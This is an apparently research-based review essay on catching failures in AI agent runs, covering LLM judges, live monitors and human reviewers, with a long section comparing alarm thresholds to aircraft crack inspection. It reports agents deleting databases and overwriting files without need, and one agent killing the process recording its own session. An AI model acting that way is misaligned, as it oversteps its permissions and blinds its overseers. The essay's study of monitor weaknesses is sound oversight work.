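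Recall is the share of failed runs that a judge flags, and precision is the share of flagged runs that failed. The table shows both for two of the judges on 600 software runs, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs flagged, out of 306 | 251 | 97 |
| Correct runs flagged, out of 294 | 161 | 50 |
| Recall | 82% | 32% |
| Precision | 61% | 66% |

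GPT-5.5 caught most of the failures but also flagged more than half of the correct runs. Claude Opus 4.6 raised far fewer false alarms and missed two-thirds of the failures.

Precision also depends on the share of runs that fail. About half of these software runs had failed. If GPT-5.5 checked 1,000 runs of which only 100 had failed, and made errors at the same rates, it would flag 82 failed runs and about 490 correct ones, so its precision would drop from 61% to 14%.

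The judges scored much higher on computer use than on software, but most of the difference probably comes from the larger share of failed runs. On computer use, GPT-5.5 had 98% recall and 79% precision. Because 75% of those runs had failed, a judge that flagged every run as a failure would have had 100% recall and 75% precision. GPT-5.5 came close to this, flagging about four in five of the correct runs. Rahman and colleagues conclude instead that failure is easier to detect in computer use than in software.

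### Locating the first mistake

Finding the exact step was much harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge on software runs, located the first mistake in 26.8% of failed runs, and GPT-5.5, the best on computer use, located it in 32.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 located it in only 7.2% of failed software runs, mainly because it had not flagged most of them. Among the runs it did flag, it found the right step 23% of the time, not far below GPT-5.5's 27%.

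Judges often came close. GPT-5.5's score on software rises from 21.9% to 48.7% if an answer within three steps of the first mistake counts as correct. An answer that close would save a person some reading, but the margin covers seven steps and the median failed software run had only 23, so a random guess would fall within it more than a quarter of the time.

In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on longer runs. They collected 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps, on tasks such as planning trips and repairing software. Models had to find the earliest decisive error that remained uncorrected at the end of the run. In one run, an agent treated nightly accommodation prices as the total for two nights. A later check corrected the food budget but left the accommodation total wrong.

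Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of searching a long log. The simplest was to put the whole log into one prompt. Their own method, RCTA, first summarises the log in segments and uses the summaries to pick out suspicious steps. It then retrieves the original text of those steps and any earlier instructions to the agent, and checks whether the error was already in the instructions. The table shows how often each model found the exact step in a sample of 200 runs.

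| Model | Whole log in one prompt | RCTA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 30.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.0% | 31.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.5% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7.5% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 3.5% | 13.5% |

The search method mattered at least as much as which of the four stronger models was used. DeepSeek V4 Flash with RCTA did better than GPT-5.6 Sol with the whole log in one prompt. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports a similar gain on another set of failed runs, where a structured analysis raised accuracy from below 4% to about 30% with GPT-4o and GPT-5.1.

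People also often disagree about which step was the first mistake. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators labelled the same run, they chose the same step in 40% of cases, and in 38% their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then settled the disagreements, so the final labels should be more reliable than one person's first attempt. Even so, a model that matches the label 30% of the time is closer to human performance than it may seem.

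Some apparent errors come from different definitions of which step counts as the mistake. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested GPT-4o on failures in which an agent often omitted a necessary action. GPT-4o did worse than a rule that always picks the last step. The model tended to choose an early cause, whereas the labels marked where the agent gave up. Explaining this convention to GPT-4o raised its accuracy to 85% on one set of runs and 31% on another, but the last-step rule still did better on both.

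### Scout, a small model trained on labelled mistakes

Rahman and colleagues also trained a small model for the job. The model, Scout, has 4 billion parameters and labels every step of a run as correct or incorrect. Its training data came from 2,416 software and computer-use runs with labels for each step. The labels gave no reasons, so Gemini 3 Flash wrote explanations, and the researchers kept only those whose verdicts matched the labels. Scout learned to imitate these explanations on 1,904 of the runs. Reinforcement learning on the same runs then rewarded it for writing accurate analyses of its own.

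The reward had to deal with the fact that most steps are correct. A model could score well on simple accuracy by calling every step correct, without ever finding a mistake. For a failed run, Scout's reward was

reward = 0.7 × *C* × *W* + 0.3 × *V*

where *C* is the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct, *W* is the share of wrong steps that it labels wrong, and *V* is 1 if it recognises that the run contains a mistake and 0 otherwise. *C* and *W* are both recalls, one for each kind of step.

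In a run with 27 correct steps and 3 wrong ones, a model that labels every step correct has *C* = 1 and *W* = 0. A model that flags two of the wrong steps and three of the correct ones has *C* = 0.89 and *W* = 0.67.

| | Average of *C* and *W* | *C* × *W* |
|---|---|---|
| Calls every step correct | 0.50 | 0 |
| Catches two mistakes, flags three correct steps | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The model that finds nothing scores almost two-thirds as high as the one that does useful work when the average is used, but it scores 0 when the product is used. A model that flags every step also scores 0 with the product, because its *C* is 0.

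Early in training, Scout may not find any of the mistakes, and the product then gives it nothing to learn from. *V* gives it some reward for noticing that something went wrong, even if it can't yet say where. *W* has no meaning for a run without mistakes, so Scout then earns the main part of the reward only if it labels every step as correct.

Rahman and colleagues report that Scout found the first mistake more accurately than much larger models on 258 runs kept out of its training. They also had Scout rate several finished attempts at the same task, then checked whether the attempt it rated highest had solved the task.

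| | Claude Opus 4.6, one attempt | Attempt chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Attempt chosen by Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 81.8% | 84.3% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.6% | 75.8% | 78.0% |

The gain on Terminal-Bench was large, at 8.4 percentage points, but that is only seven or eight of the benchmark's 89 tasks. Most of Scout's training runs also came from terminal work. The gain was smaller on SWE-bench, a set of software repairs, where another agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash, solved 76.8% in one attempt without Scout. On BixBench, which tests biological data analysis and was not part of Scout's training, choosing among attempts raised success from 50.1% to 53.2%.

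Choosing among attempts does not stop errors within them. If an agent deletes a customer database on its first attempt, picking the code from its fourth attempt won't bring the data back. The method suits tasks that an agent can repeat in disposable copies of the environment, and each attempt costs money.

### Raising an alarm while the run continues

A judge that reads a finished run can use the ending to work out which earlier step was wrong, but a live monitor has only the steps so far. Zhao and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a live monitor on 2,659 partial runs, cut from 600 full runs, half of which had failed. Without knowing the outcome, the model judged whether each partial run had already passed its lock-in point, after which the annotators had seen no correct recovery. It received either the task's name alone or the name and the task's main requirements.

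82% of the monitor's alarms were correct, but it missed most of the runs that were past lock-in, even when it had the requirements.

| Cause of the decisive error | Recall with task name only | Recall with requirements |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | 18.2% | 28.8% |
| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |
| Unchecked assumption | 15% | 32% |
| Gap in capability | 12% | 30% |
| Obstacle in the environment | 38% | 42% |

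Giving the monitor the requirements helped most where the agent's behaviour looked normal in itself. A monitor can't detect that an agent has ignored a requirement it was never given, whereas problems with the environment often produce error messages. The monitor raised false alarms on only 2–3% of the early parts of successful runs, so it wasn't simply predicting failure whenever a task was difficult.

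The alarms also came too late. The median lead time, the number of steps between an alarm and lock-in, was zero, and the monitor flagged only 3.7–8.7% of failures before lock-in. An operator who relied on it would mostly have learned that a run was already locked into failure. Stopping the run at that point could save computing time but would seldom rescue the task.

The wording of the question given to the monitor probably contributed to this result. Zhao and colleagues asked it whether the run had already passed lock-in, so an earlier alarm would have been wrong. A monitor that looked for any uncorrected error might raise alarms sooner, but would probably raise more false ones. No monitor that reads only completed steps could have caught in time the 39% of decisive errors that locked in immediately.

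Other live monitors have done somewhat better than chance. *Last Step Matters* (2026) used GLM-5.1 to watch another model, GLM-4.7, search the web for answers. Halfway through a run, the monitor scored 0.68 at telling failures from successes, where guessing would score 0.5. The agent's stated confidence scored 0.56. By the end, the agent's confidence scored 0.93 and the monitor 0.81. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026), the best scores on two web benchmarks were about 0.72 early in a run and 0.78 late.

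These scores probably overstate how well the monitors work because they mix easy and hard tasks, the problem that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues identified. These researchers also replayed recorded runs to find out when it would be better to abandon an attempt and use the saved tokens elsewhere. A monitor would need to score roughly 0.84 to 0.93 within a single task to justify abandoning a run, but early monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55. A weaker monitor might be good enough for a milder response, such as repeating a check that takes little compute.

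More reliable warning signs can appear very late. *Strained Coherence* (2026) looked for one in the reasoning of coding agents. In one set of 44 runs, the sign appeared in 16, and 15 of those 16 failed. But in the failed runs it first appeared a median of 84% of the way through, typically nine reasoning steps before the end.

### Harm inside runs that pass

A judge that looks only for mistakes in how the agent does the task can miss damage to something else, such as the 65 unsafe and mostly irreversible actions that Rahman and colleagues found in their runs. They had a language model read each suspicious action in the context of the whole run and judge whether the task needed it, whether anyone could reverse it and whether the agent had acknowledged the risk.

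The most common unsafe actions were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13). The judge decided that none of the 65 was necessary, and the agent acknowledged the risk in only 3% of cases. In one run that solved its task, the agent killed the process recording its own session.

A scan for dangerous text patterns would have missed 77% of these actions. Such a scan can search for a deletion command, but it can't detect whether an ordinary command will overwrite the only copy of a file. For example, a scan for deletion commands would probably have missed the Prisma command that emptied two live databases.

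Estimates of how many solved runs contained such harm range from 3 to 14 because two judges disagreed about which actions were unsafe. The 65 cases show that such actions exist and that simple scans miss many of them, but they don't give a reliable rate.

### People who check an agent's work

A person with the final say can't stop a mistake they don't see. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. For each person, the agent wrote two correct programs, two with an error that made the supplied tests fail, and two with a defect that the tests did not catch. The researchers had warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

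People fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so asking "Are you sure?" would have done little to separate good approvals from bad ones.

In 65 of the 71 misses, people did some checking beyond the required tests, so carelessness doesn't explain most of them. But often these checks could not have revealed the defect. For example, one program ignored refunds that it should have subtracted from a customer's bill. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not show this, and a test with a cancelled charge would not. A test with a charge and an equal refund would show it, because the balance should be zero.

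Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt at checking got:

- In 23 cases the extra checking stayed generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code.
- In 40 cases people tested something specific to the task, and 35 of these tests produced evidence of the defect.
- People recognised what the evidence meant in 30 of those 35 cases and fixed the defect in 26. They fixed two more defects by other routes, such as reading the code directly.

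People mostly had trouble producing the right evidence, but usually understood it once they had it. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the record often already contained evidence against the agents' error, but the agents rarely acted on it. The comparison is rough because their study included only failures. Still, it suggests that a reviewer would benefit from knowing which requirements the tests leave out, as well as whether the tests passed.

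Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often gave agents multi-step tasks did no better than those who rarely did. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not, though some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the defect rather than finding it.

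After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their programs had performed. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, mainly because they chose better checks and understood the results better. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Participants' average confidence barely changed.

The experiment differed from ordinary work in ways that could have raised or lowered the results. The programs were short, which should make defects easier to find than in a large repository. But nothing important depended on them, and one participant said that a serious task would have received more checking. People fixed the hardest defect 8% of the time and the easiest 75% of the time, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

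People in this experiment were also required to review finished code. In ordinary work, few people may watch an agent while it runs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers did little monitoring in real time and mainly reviewed the work afterwards. A later review can catch a bad program before anyone uses it, but it can't stop an agent from deleting a database.

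A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a program that had failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, reviewers would be least attentive after a run of good work, and reliable agents would produce many such runs.

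## How engineers decide which cracks matter

Aircraft inspectors miss cracks, much as people and models miss mistakes in an agent's run. Engineers therefore design aircraft to stay safe with undetected cracks, an approach called damage tolerance. They assume that every important part already contains a flaw, calculate how large it can grow before the part fails, and schedule inspections so that someone should find it before it reaches that size.

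### From glass to aircraft

In 1921, the English engineer A. A. Griffith explained why glass breaks at about a hundredth of the stress theoretically needed to pull its atoms apart. He cut cracks into glass specimens and found that the breaking stress multiplied by the square root of the crack's length was nearly constant. A crack four times as long therefore halves the strength. Metals resist cracks far better than Griffith's theory predicted, because the metal at a crack's tip stretches and absorbs energy. In the 1950s, George Irwin of the US Naval Research Laboratory accounted for this energy and described the stress near the tip with a single number, the stress intensity.

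Aircraft designers once mostly checked whether a new structure was strong enough and gave little thought to cracks. On 13 March 1958, two US Air Force B-47 bombers broke up on separate flights because of fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loads. The Air Force then began to test airframes under simulated flights and divided the hours they lasted by a safety factor, usually four, to get a "safe life" (Lincoln, 2000, *Effect of Aircraft Failures on USAF Structural Requirements*).

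This method doesn't account for parts that leave the factory already cracked, as the F-111 fighter-bomber showed. A test wing box survived 16,000 simulated hours under loads harsher than normal service, which the Air Force took as proof of a 6,000-hour life. In December 1969, an F-111 lost a wing after about 100 flight hours. The wing had cracked during manufacture, and magnetic, ultrasonic and X-ray inspections had all missed the flaw. The test had shown only how long a wing box without such a flaw would last.

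The Air Force wrote damage tolerance into its standards in 1972, according to *Historical Perspective on Structural Integrity in the USAF*, part of AFGROW's online design handbook. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) added similar requirements for airliners in 1978. Its current guidance, *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011), still allows a safe-life approach for parts where damage tolerance is impractical, such as landing gear.

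### The same crack under different loads

The stress intensity at the tip of a crack is

*K* = *Yσ*√(π*a*)

Here *σ* is the stress in the part away from the crack, in megapascals (MPa), and *a* is the length of the crack in metres, measured from the edge of the part. *Y* adjusts for the shape of the part and the crack, and is about 1.12 for a short crack at the edge of a wide plate. The part breaks when *K* reaches *K*c, the fracture toughness of the material, which engineers measure in a laboratory. Setting *K* equal to *K*c and solving for the length gives the critical size:

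*a*c = (1/π)(*K*c/(*Yσ*))²

Suppose a plate has a toughness of 30 MPa√m and its load cycles between zero and 150 MPa. All values in this example are illustrative. The critical size is then (1/π)(30/168)² = 0.0102 metres, or about 10 mm.

Because the stress is squared, doubling it divides the critical size by four.

| Peak stress | Critical size | *K* for a 5 mm crack | Does a 5 mm crack break the plate? |
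|---|---|---|---|
| 75 MPa | 41 mm | 10.5 MPa√m | No |
| 150 MPa | 10 mm | 21.1 MPa√m | No |
| 300 MPa | 2.5 mm | 42.1 MPa√m | Yes |

An inspector who measures a 5 mm crack therefore can't tell whether it is dangerous without knowing the load. Loads can change after the engineers have done their calculations. The Air Force designed the B-47 to bomb from high altitude, then in 1957 began flying it low, through rougher air and with violent pull-ups. In a similar case that Lincoln describes, the training command changed how it flew the T-38 trainer without telling the maintenance engineers. They kept the old inspection intervals, and an aircraft failed.

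### How fast a crack grows

A crack below the critical size can still grow a little each time the load rises and falls. The Paris law, which Paul Paris and Fazil Erdogan published in 1963, gives the rate:

*da*/*dN* = *C*(Δ*K*)ᵐ

The left side is the growth in metres per load cycle. Δ*K* is the difference between the highest and lowest stress intensity in the cycle, and *C* and *m* are constants that engineers estimate from tests on the material. In the example the load returns to zero, so Δ*K* equals the highest *K*. With *m* = 3 and *C* = 10⁻¹⁰, the crack grows faster as it gets longer.

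| Crack length | Δ*K* | Growth per cycle | Cycles left before the plate breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 13.3 MPa√m | 0.24 thousandths of a mm | 9,400 |
| 4 mm | 18.8 MPa√m | 0.67 thousandths of a mm | 4,500 |
| 8 mm | 26.6 MPa√m | 1.9 thousandths of a mm | 950 |

The last column comes from adding up the growth from the starting length *a*₀ to the critical length. For *m* = 3, the number of cycles is

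*N* = 2(1/√*a*₀ − 1/√*a*c) / (*C*(*Yσ*√π)³)

For a crack that starts at 2 mm, this gives 2 × (22.4 − 9.9)/0.00264, or about 9,400 cycles. In an airliner's fuselage, one cycle is roughly one flight, because the cabin pressure rises after take-off and falls before landing. At six flights a day, the crack would break the plate in a little over four years. Doubling the peak stress to 300 MPa would cut this to about 240 cycles, because the crack would grow eight times as fast and the critical size would be much smaller.

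If 2 mm is the smallest crack that inspectors can reliably find, inspecting every 4,700 cycles gives them two chances to find it. In the worst case, the crack reaches 2 mm just after an inspection, so it is 3.8 mm long at the next one and about 10 mm at the one after that, when the plate is about to break. US military guidance sets the interval between repeat inspections at no more than half the time a crack takes to grow from a detectable size to failure.

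Finding smaller cracks helps more than using tougher metal, at least in this example. If inspectors could find 1 mm cracks, they would gain another 7,000 cycles. Doubling the toughness would quadruple the critical size but add only 3,800 cycles, because a crack spends most of its life short and grows quickly once it is long.

Another way to limit the starting size is to load the part and see whether it breaks. After the F-111 crash, the Air Force cooled each aircraft to −40°C and loaded it to its design limit. Steel is less tough when cold, so a smaller crack can break it. If cooling reduced the toughness in the example from 30 to 24, the critical size at 150 MPa would drop to 6.5 mm. A plate that survived the test could not contain a longer crack, so it would have at least 1,900 cycles left at normal temperature. Lincoln reports 11 major failures in the F-111 tests, all from defects that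 could have caused a crash.

The Paris law works best at moderate growth rates. The fine structure of the metal affects how very short cracks grow, and an occasional heavy load can slow later growth by stretching the metal at the crack's tip. The FAA therefore asks manufacturers to consider operating experience when they plan inspections.

### What an inspection can miss

The 2 mm starting size depends on what inspectors can find. Engineers measure this with a probability-of-detection curve, which shows the share of cracks of each size that an inspection method finds. They give inspectors specimens with cracks of known sizes to draw the curve, and specimens without cracks to count false alarms.

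The usual standard is the crack size that inspectors find 90% of the time, with 95% confidence. Engineers estimate this size from tests on a limited number of cracks, so their best estimate will be too small about half the time. They therefore use a larger value, calculated so that it would exceed the true 90% size in 95% of similar tests.

A simple version of the test uses 29 cracks of the same size, and an inspector must find all of them to meet the standard (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2023, *NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology*). An inspector who finds only 90% of such cracks would pass 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹), so inspectors below the standard rarely pass by luck.

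The Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009) defines the aim of tests of inspection systems as finding "the largest crack the system can miss", which is a better basis for an inspection schedule than the smallest crack anyone has found. Suppose an inspector once found a 0.5 mm crack in the example plate. A crack of that size takes about 26,400 cycles to grow to the critical size, so a designer might schedule inspections every 13,200 cycles. But if the inspector usually misses cracks that small and overlooks one of 2 mm, the plate will break after 9,400 cycles, before the next inspection.

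Detection sizes can be too optimistic even when engineers follow this principle. Parker and colleagues re-examined a 1973 study behind some of NASA's standard sizes, in which five to seven inspectors looked for 420 cracks with each method. The original analysis pooled cracks of very different sizes to get a large enough sample. One inspector's pooled cracks ranged from about 0.4 mm to 4.5 mm deep, so success with deep cracks could hide failures with shallow ones. Chemical etching had also made many cracks easier to see. Many NASA programmes have nevertheless used the resulting sizes successfully. Parker and colleagues found no record of why engineers had settled on 90% and 95%.

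Two inspections that each find 90% of cracks would together miss 1% if their misses were independent. But the Department of Defense warns that repeated inspections with the same system are not independent, because whatever hid a crack the first time may hide it again. A crack that has grown between inspections should be easier to find, but several methods may all miss one at an awkward angle, as they did the F-111 flaw.

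Inspection also can't be the only protection. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* points out that a single inspection with a 90% chance of detecting a flaw reduces the chance of failure by only about a factor of ten, whereas the FAA allows no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Much of the remaining safety has to come from good manufacturing and from structures whose other parts can carry the load if one breaks.

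### Small cracks that join up

The calculation so far covers one crack, but an ageing aircraft can have hundreds. Widespread fatigue damage occurs when many cracks, each acceptable alone, together leave the structure too weak for its required loads. Four 3 mm cracks in a line are each well below the 10 mm limit in the example, but if they join, they form a crack at least 12 mm long. The combined crack reaches a dangerous size suddenly, without the slow growth that the inspection schedule is based on.

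On 28 April 1988, Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737, was flying between Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when about 18 feet of its upper fuselage tore away. A flight attendant was swept out and killed. The pilots landed the aircraft on Maui. The FAA's *Boeing 737-200* traces the failure to a joint between overlapping panels of the aircraft's skin. An adhesive was supposed to carry the load across the joint, but where the bond failed, the load passed to the rivets. The sharp edges of the rivet holes concentrated the stress, and cracks formed at many neighbouring holes.

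The US accident investigator, the NTSB (1989), concluded that these cracks had probably linked up quickly. It inferred this from the rest of the aircraft and the history of similar joints, because searchers never recovered the missing section. Five cracks in another joint, which stayed attached, had each grown by less than 0.5 mm in the 2,624 flights before the accident, so anyone watching one of them would have seen little cause for alarm.

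Several protections failed together. Designers had assumed that straps inside the fuselage would stop a long crack and make the skin flap open, releasing the pressure safely and making the damage obvious, so a special inspection programme for older aircraft left out the skin. Boeing separately recommended checking all these joints, but the FAA required checks on only two, which did not include the one that failed.

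Aloha also scheduled its inspections by flight hours, although cracks in a pressurised fuselage grow mainly with the number of flights. Boeing recommended heavy checks every 20,000 flight hours and assumed about 1.5 flights per hour, which meant 30,000 flights between checks. Aloha carried out its checks every 15,000 hours, but its routes were short and its aircraft made about three flights per hour in the air, so they could make 45,000 flights between checks.

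Inspectors had also missed cracks that they should have been able to find. In November 1987, five cracks in one of the joints that Aloha did check were between 2.3 and 3.3 mm long. After the accident, the airline's inspectors reliably found cracks longer than 2 mm with an electrical probe. The NTSB could not establish whether inspectors had done the earlier probe inspection badly or not at all. It noted that the work was tedious, with about 1,300 rivets to examine by eye, and that people who keep finding no cracks begin to expect none.

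The FAA no longer lets manufacturers rely on inspections alone where widespread fatigue damage is possible. The FAA (1998) required manufacturers to test full-scale structures to show that such damage would not occur within the aircraft's planned life. Manufacturers must now also set a limit, in flights or flight hours, and show that widespread fatigue damage is unlikely before the aircraft reaches it. Nobody may fly the aircraft beyond that limit without new evidence and approval. Until the tests are finished, an aircraft may make no more than half as many flights as the test structure has completed. The rules for interacting cracks are still developing, and the FAA's advisers made further recommendations in ARAC's *Transport Airplane Metallic and Composite Structures Working Group* (2023).

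## Whether critical flaw size helps set alarm thresholds for agents

If errors in an agent's run had a size, a growth rate and a critical size, as cracks do, an operator could work out how often to check the run and which alarms to act on.

No published work seems to use critical flaw size to set alarm thresholds for agents, so the comparison below is new and untested. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adapts many established engineering methods to AI, including accelerated tests and statistical models of repeated failures, but not crack-growth or damage-tolerance methods.

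*ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) describes the nearest thing to predictive maintenance, a company's own system that combines 20 signals from a group of agents into a health score out of 100 and forecasts the score eight hours ahead. Over 15 days, the best forecasting method was wrong by 1.2 points on average. It predicted the direction of change correctly 76.8% of the time, but the score fell in 76.8% of cases, so always forecasting a fall would have done as well. Only two periods of degradation occurred, too few to show whether the forecasts give useful warning.

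### Matching cracks to wrong state

| For a crack | For an error in an agent's run |
|---|---|
| Length | How much later work depends on the wrong state, and how hard it is to reverse |
| Load on the part | What the agent has permission to do, and what the task demands |
| Toughness of the metal | Backups, tests and other routes to the correct information |
| Critical size | The lock-in point |
| Smallest size inspectors reliably find | The first visible sign |

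The most convincing parallel is between the load on a part and an agent's permissions. Whether a crack is dangerous depends on the stress the part is under, and whether a wrong guess about a storage volume is harmless or ruinous depends on what the agent's access token allows. An operator therefore can't tell how dangerous a step is only from how wrong it is.

An agent's load can also change during a run, as it did when the PocketOS agent found a token that could delete production data. A schedule of checks based on the agent's original permissions would then have been out of date.

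The match for flaw length is much weaker, because it combines how much later work depends on an error with how hard the error is to undo, and these can vary separately. When GPT-5 wrote a website in the wrong directory, every new page added to the work that depended on the mistake, but one command could still have moved them all. When an agent empties a database, the loss may be permanent even if no later step uses the data. There is no obvious way to measure both errors on one scale.

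### Symptoms that arrive too late

In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the median decisive error came at step 7, the median lock-in (when the flaw became critical) at about step 12, and the median first visible sign at about step 16. Inspectors can usually find a fatigue crack well before it reaches its critical size, but an alarm triggered by an error message from these agents would typically have come after the flaw was critical. In the 28% of failed runs that showed no sign, the alarm would never have come.

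The first two medians are five steps apart. Engineers commonly inspect at half the available interval, which here would mean checking every two steps, rounding down. But the gap between two medians isn't the same as the typical gap within a run, as three invented runs show.

| Run | Decisive error | Lock-in | Steps between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Step 3 | Step 14 | 11 |
| B | Step 7 | Step 8 | 1 |
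| C | Step 12 | Step 12 | 0 |

The median error is at step 7 and the median lock-in is at step 12, yet the median window is one step. The real runs had the same three medians. A check every two steps could come too late for run B and would come too late for run C.

The medians also hide failed runs in which a sign of error appeared before lock-in, while the run could still be saved.

How early a checker can detect an error depends on what it looks at. In 32 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, evidence against the error already existed when the agent made it. A checker that compared the agent's belief with that evidence could have flagged the error immediately. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent checker could have caught the problem in 74% of the runs, but they did not test this by rerunning any of them with one.

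### Why most alarms would be false

Checking more often also produces more false alarms. Suppose that 3% of an agent's steps are wrong, which is about the rate that Rahman and colleagues found after a correct step in software engineering. A checker catches 80% of the wrong steps and also flags 10% of the correct ones. In 1,000 steps:

- 30 steps are wrong, and the checker flags 24 of them.
- 970 steps are correct, and the checker flags 97 of them.

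Only 24 of the 121 alarms are real, or about one in five.

A real check would also raise mostly false alarms if invalid commands were rare. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a program that examines shell commands before they run. On 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. If 3% of an agent's commands were invalid, 23% of the alarms would be real. Another version, which may decline to judge when unsure, caught the same share of invalid commands but flagged 7.0% of the valid ones. At that 3% rate, about 30% of its alarms would be real.

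An operator's trust in an alarm should therefore depend more on the false alarm rate than on how many errors are missed. In the original example, only 24% of alarms would be real even with perfect detection. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 2.5% would make about half of them real, with detection still at 80%.

False alarms add up over a run. If each correct step has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, an operator who stopped the agent at every alarm would interrupt about 97% of perfect 33-step runs. *E-valuator* (2025) addresses this by turning a checker's scores for each step into an alarm rule that limits the share of successful runs it flags. This makes the alarms easier to trust but doesn't guarantee that the rule will catch many failures.

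An alarm is also more likely to be real after a wrong step. In the software runs, 40% of the steps that followed a wrong step were wrong too. At that rate, 84% of the same checker's alarms at those steps would be real. An operator who has just confirmed an error should therefore take the next alarm much more seriously than an alarm in a run that has gone well so far.

### When a check is worth its cost

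Whether to check a step also depends on what an error there would cost. Let *p* be the chance of an error, *L* the loss it would cause, and *c* the cost of a check that always catches it in time. Without the check, the expected loss is *pL*. With the check, the cost is *c*. Checking is worthwhile when

*p* > *c*/*L*

Suppose a check takes as much work as one ordinary step. If an error would waste 20 steps of work, checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 5%. If it would do damage equivalent to 2,000 steps of work, the threshold drops to 0.05%. A 3% error rate per step is below the first threshold but 60 times the second. By this rule, someone should check almost every irreversible action that could do serious damage, even when the agent is very reliable.

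An imperfect check raises both thresholds. If the check catches 80% of errors, the thresholds become 6.25% for routine actions and 0.0625% for irreversible ones. If it also raises a false alarm on 10% of correct steps, and each false alarm takes as much effort to investigate as five steps, they rise to about 9% and 0.09%. In both cases, the threshold for routine actions is still about 100 times the threshold for irreversible ones.

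*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a related rule for a chain of steps in which each step may inherit an error from its input or make a fresh one. A check on the input can catch only the inherited error. A stronger check is worth buying if

extra cost ≤ *λ*(1 − *g*)*μ* × extra detection

where *λ* is the loss from a wrong output, *g* is the chance of a fresh error, and *μ* is the chance that the input is already wrong.

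However, *μ* depends on the checks at earlier steps. In a long chain with 3% fresh errors and a loss of 20 per wrong output, the share of wrong outputs settles at 5.8% if every check catches half of the inherited errors. At that value of *μ*, the formula gives a benefit of 0.34 step-costs for raising detection to 80% at one step. Raising it at every step gives a larger benefit, 0.42 step-costs per step, because fewer errors then reach later steps. The share of wrong outputs falls to 3.7%, but even perfect checks couldn't bring it below 3% because the agent would still make fresh errors.

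*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) analyses an agent that can act on a stored memory, check it first, or decline to act. Above a certain potential loss, acting is too risky even if an imperfect check gives a favourable result, so the check is not worth doing.

For example, suppose a memory has a 5% chance of being wrong, checking it takes one step and gives the right answer 90% of the time, and handing the decision to a person takes ten steps. The table gives the expected loss in steps for each choice, assuming the person always decides correctly.

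| Loss if the agent acts on a wrong memory | Act at once | Check, and hand over only if the check fails | Hand over at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 3.4 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 12.4 | 10 |

After a favourable check, the memory still has a 0.58% chance of being wrong. With a potential loss of 2,000, the expected loss is 11.6, more than the cost of asking the person. Checking every irreversible action is therefore not enough when the possible loss is very large. In those cases, the agent needs a much better check or should leave the decision to the person. That also carries a risk that the table leaves out, because people miss errors too.

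### Where the comparison breaks down

None of these cost calculations uses the size of a flaw, so they can be done even though nobody has a scale for measuring it. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) comes fairly close to such a scale for software projects. When an agent breaks a test, it tracks the broken test through the later stages of the project until the test passes again or the trial ends. The number of broken tests is a rough measure of how far an error has spread, but it requires a good set of tests and is available only after the damage has begun.

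The drop in an agent's chance of success would be a more general measure, but Shen and colleagues needed thousands of restarts to estimate it, which is far too many for a live alarm.

There is no equivalent of the Paris law for agents either. Lee argues that recovery becomes steadily less likely as a run drifts away from the usual ways of solving a task, but this doesn't give a rate from which to calculate how many steps remain. The rate probably also varies widely, since a wrong belief can go unused for most of a run and then determine the next action.

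Agents can also recover from errors, whereas *Materials Behavior as Mechanism Ensembles* (2026) notes that damage-tolerance design treats crack growth as irreversible. Agents still solved the task in 72% of the software runs in which Rahman and colleagues marked a first mistake. An operator who abandoned every run at the first mistake would have lost all of those successes.

Some errors have no growth period. In 39% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the decisive error and lock-in came at the same step. These cases resemble a sound part that breaks because the load exceeds its strength. Limiting the load can prevent such a break, but inspecting the part more often can't. For an agent, limiting the load means narrowing its permissions or checking an action before it takes effect.

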